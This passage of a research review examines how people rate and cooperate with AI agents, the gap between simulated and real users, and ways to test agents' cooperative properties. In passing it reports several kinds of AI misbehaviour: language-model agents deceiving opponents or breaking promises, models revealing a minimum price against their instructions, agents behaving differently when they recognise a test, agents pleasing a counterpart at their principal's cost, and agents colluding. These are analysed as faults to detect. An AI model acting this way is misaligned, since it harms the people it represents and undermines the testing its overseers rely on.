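The training had a large effect on people's impressions. In the first experiment, people gave the 45° agents an average of 3.52 for warmth and the 0° agents 1.75. They gave steady agents an average of 3.53 for competence and clumsy ones 3.00. The next table shows how these impressions relate to people's preferences.

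| Experiment | Participants | Preference | Odds ratio for warmth | Odds ratio for competence | Fit using ratings | Fit using points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | Stated | 2.23 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 99 | Stated | 2.63 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 301 | Revealed | 2.10 | No significant effect | 0.24 | 0.10 |

In the third experiment, each additional point of warmth multiplied the odds that a person would play with the agent again by 2.10. That would raise a 50% chance to about 68%. The last two columns show, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the ratings and the person's own points explain the preferences. The ratings explained the preferences better than the points did in all three experiments.

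Stated and revealed preferences agreed about warmth but differed about competence. When people compared two agents, they tended to prefer the one that seemed less competent. This makes some sense in Coins, where a selfish agent that plays well takes more of the other player's coins, and people did prefer the clumsy selfish agent to the steady one. When people chose whether to play again, in the third experiment, perceived competence had no significant effect. But that experiment also changed the alternative from another agent to playing alone, so the difference may not be due to giving people a real choice.

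Ratings may have predicted preferences better than points because the screen showed only the last three coins collected and no running total, so participants had to guess how well they were doing. Points might predict better if people could see them. Asking about warmth just before the choice may also have made people think about it more. Even so, warmth remained the stronger predictor when McKee and colleagues considered both together, and the more recent *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* reports a related effect on trust.

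### When people like an agent but don't cooperate with it

People's ratings of an agent sometimes match its scores, but not always. In the road game, people rated SARL the most generous agent, and it also scored highest. In Project Deal, however, people whose agents got worse prices rated their deals as equally fair, so a survey alone would not have revealed their losses.

People may also like an agent and still take advantage of it. Some participants in Coins wrote that they felt guilty about taking coins from the generous agents. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in an experiment with 1,152 people. Participants played ten one-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages with that partner before choosing. In the main setting, participants knew whether their partners were people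 or machines.

The machines were language-model agents, each given one of three sets of instructions. "Selfish" agents pursued their own interest, "cooperative" agents tried to help their partner, and "fair" agents balanced their own interest against the joint interest while slightly favouring their own. People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agents, and even less with the selfish ones.

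Participants rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy, likable, cooperative and fair than human partners. The best predictor of whether someone cooperated was how many other participants they expected to cooperate. With the cooperative agents, some participants expected others to reciprocate, while some expected others to exploit the agents.

The fair agents sometimes broke their promises, and people cooperated most with agents that did so occasionally. But the fair and cooperative agents had different instructions and wrote different messages, and any of these differences could explain why people treated them differently. The result therefore doesn't show that a designer should program an agent to break promises.

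A test also has to give participants the same information about the agent that people will have in real use. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), which combines the results of many experiments, finds that people share less with agents than with human partners and feel less guilt towards agents. They also see agents as less likable and less competent. If a company tests an agent on people who think it is human and then tells customers that it is a machine, the customers may be less cooperative than the test participants were.

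### Simulated people

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong and often rated the agent more favourably.

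*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers least resembled real users who spoke Indian English or African American English.

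Language models also differ from people in strategic games. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, an early study found that GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated much more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed. Most of the small open models tested either were highly cooperative in both cases or cooperated more when partners changed. A designer who tested a reciprocity-based strategy on these models would learn little about whether it works on people. In the price negotiations in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), several small OpenAI models playing the seller violated their instructions by revealing their minimum price early.

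*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people with language models in a war game based on *Risk*. Four players fight over 12 territories, and the first to control two secretly assigned regions wins. Players can negotiate in private and send troops to support each other, but nothing forces them to keep their agreements. Forty students and faculty members played 82 games, each with one person against three language models. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with models as all four players. In the table, "average model" refers to a mixture of six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest.

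| | People | Average model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Agreements per deal | 1.52 | 2.25 | 1.97 |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People made simpler deals and hardly ever promised troops to an opponent. They were also clearly less reliable partners than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference between people and the average model in keeping agreements (56.3% versus 67.6%) falls just short of statistical significance, so it may be due to chance.

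A designer who relied on simulated opponents could draw the wrong conclusion from this game. O'Neill and colleagues raised the models' win rate from 22.2% to 30.9% by telling them to bargain aggressively, and to 32.7% by telling them to deceive opponents when necessary. But all the opponents were language models, which accepted most proposals. People make more counteroffers and abandon more negotiations, so the same tactics might work less well on them, though nobody tested this.

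Simulated users are still useful for finding obvious failures cheaply and comparing many versions of an agent before a test with people. If a failure appears with one simulator but not another, the designer should test for it with people before changing the agent.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

An agent may also do well in a test because it met similar partners in training. To detect this, a designer needs to test it with partners and situations it has never seen. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that tested agents this way. The contest used Concordia, a program in which language-model agents act out situations in ordinary language while another model, the game master, determines what happens.

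The contest had five kinds of scenario:

- contestants on a reality show play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken;
- friends who prefer different pubs try to end up in the same one, though a pub may close unexpectedly;
- fruit merchants haggle over prices;
- workers decide whether to strike for higher wages, which succeeds only if enough of them join;
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.

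The organisers tested each agent in two ways. In "resident" tests, most of the players were copies of the agent and a few followed another strategy, which showed whether the copies kept cooperating when newcomers joined. In "visitor" tests, the agent joined a group that mostly followed another strategy and had to work out how the others behaved. The other players included naive altruists, stubborn players and players who cooperated only if others did. Some groups offered no real chance to cooperate, so an agent that cooperated with everyone would lose points.

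Twenty-five teams entered. They all used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote only the code around it, such as instructions and memory. The teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final scores came from 14 new ones.

On a scale from 0 (the worst possible score) to 1 (the best), the average agent scored 0.426. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline that the organisers call the "rational agent". Agents did worst when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these requirements lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

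Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on new ones, perhaps because the teams had fitted them too closely to the practice scenarios. A test without new scenarios would not have revealed this. The scores are weak evidence about current agents, since the model was small and sometimes produced irrelevant text. The agents' partners were also programs, so a good score would not have shown that an agent could cooperate with people.

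### Measuring properties instead of games

If an agent cooperates in a test, the designer still needs to know why. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that more experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma are unlikely to explain this. Besides the effects of framing and training data, it gives three reasons. First, such experiments tend to be so simple that their results may not carry over to more complex situations. Second, a model may cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its goal, in which case a more capable version might defect. The models that paid into a common fund even when there was no risk of disaster could be an example. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use.

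Under the proposal, researchers would first find out how a property affects what happens when agents interact, and then use many different tasks to measure how strongly an agent has that property. For instance, one study found that agents managed a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone did the same. A researcher could then test an agent for this kind of reasoning without simulating a whole fishing community.

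The foundation lists 27 properties in five groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Altruism, spite, how much future rewards count |
| Understanding itself and others | Predicting responses, judging who is trustworthy |
| Communication and commitment | Keeping promises, protecting private information, deception |
| Norms | Recognising and following norms, punishing those who break them |
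| Strategy | Finding Pareto improvements, resisting exploitation |

The list includes both desirable and undesirable properties, and some are desirable only in combination. An agent that keeps its promises is a better partner, but if it can't judge who else is trustworthy, it will be easy to exploit. Tests also have to separate what an agent can do from what it tends to do, since an agent may be able to deceive a buyer but never do so.

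This approach could explain failures that a single score can't, and short, varied tasks are harder to recognise as tests. But if researchers leave an important property off the list or define one badly, an agent could pass every test and still fail when it meets others. The foundation therefore keeps full scenarios to check whether agents with certain measured properties behave as predicted. The Concordia organisers worked in the opposite direction. They labelled in advance the skills each scenario required, then estimated each agent's skills from its scores.

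### Signs of common design faults

Records of individual encounters can help a designer diagnose an agent's faults, especially if the agent logs its predictions of the person's actions and of its own payoff. Each fault below tends to leave a particular sign in these records, though the sign may also have other causes.

- The agent treats the person as an opponent: it earns little more than its guaranteed minimum, and both parties miss outcomes that they would have preferred.
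- The agent assumes that the person shares its goal: it does well with people who go along with its plan and very badly with people who want something else.
- The agent trained only with copies of itself: its score is high with those copies and much lower with people or with agents from another training run.
- The agent relies too heavily on an inaccurate human model: it regularly earns less than it predicted, most of all from the actions it chooses most often.
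- The human model ignores adaptation: its predictions are accurate at first and get worse as people gain experience with the agent.
- The agent gives the person's utility too little weight: people follow its advice less over time, accept losses to punish it, or leave when they can.
- The agent cooperates whatever the other party does: people rate it highly but often defect, and its score falls as they learn that it won't respond.
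- The agent punishes too harshly: one mistake leads to a long series of defections by both parties.
- The agent insists on a single rule of fairness: negotiations fail even though both parties' offers are reasonable, and the failures are concentrated among partners who favour a different rule.
- The agent knows too little about its principal: it gets good prices and stays within its limits, but the principal returns the goods or would have chosen something else.
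- The agent is too eager to please the counterpart: the counterpart is very satisfied, while the principal pays for discounts, refunds and sales below cost.
- The agent colludes: its own score and its partner's rise together while outsiders' scores fall.
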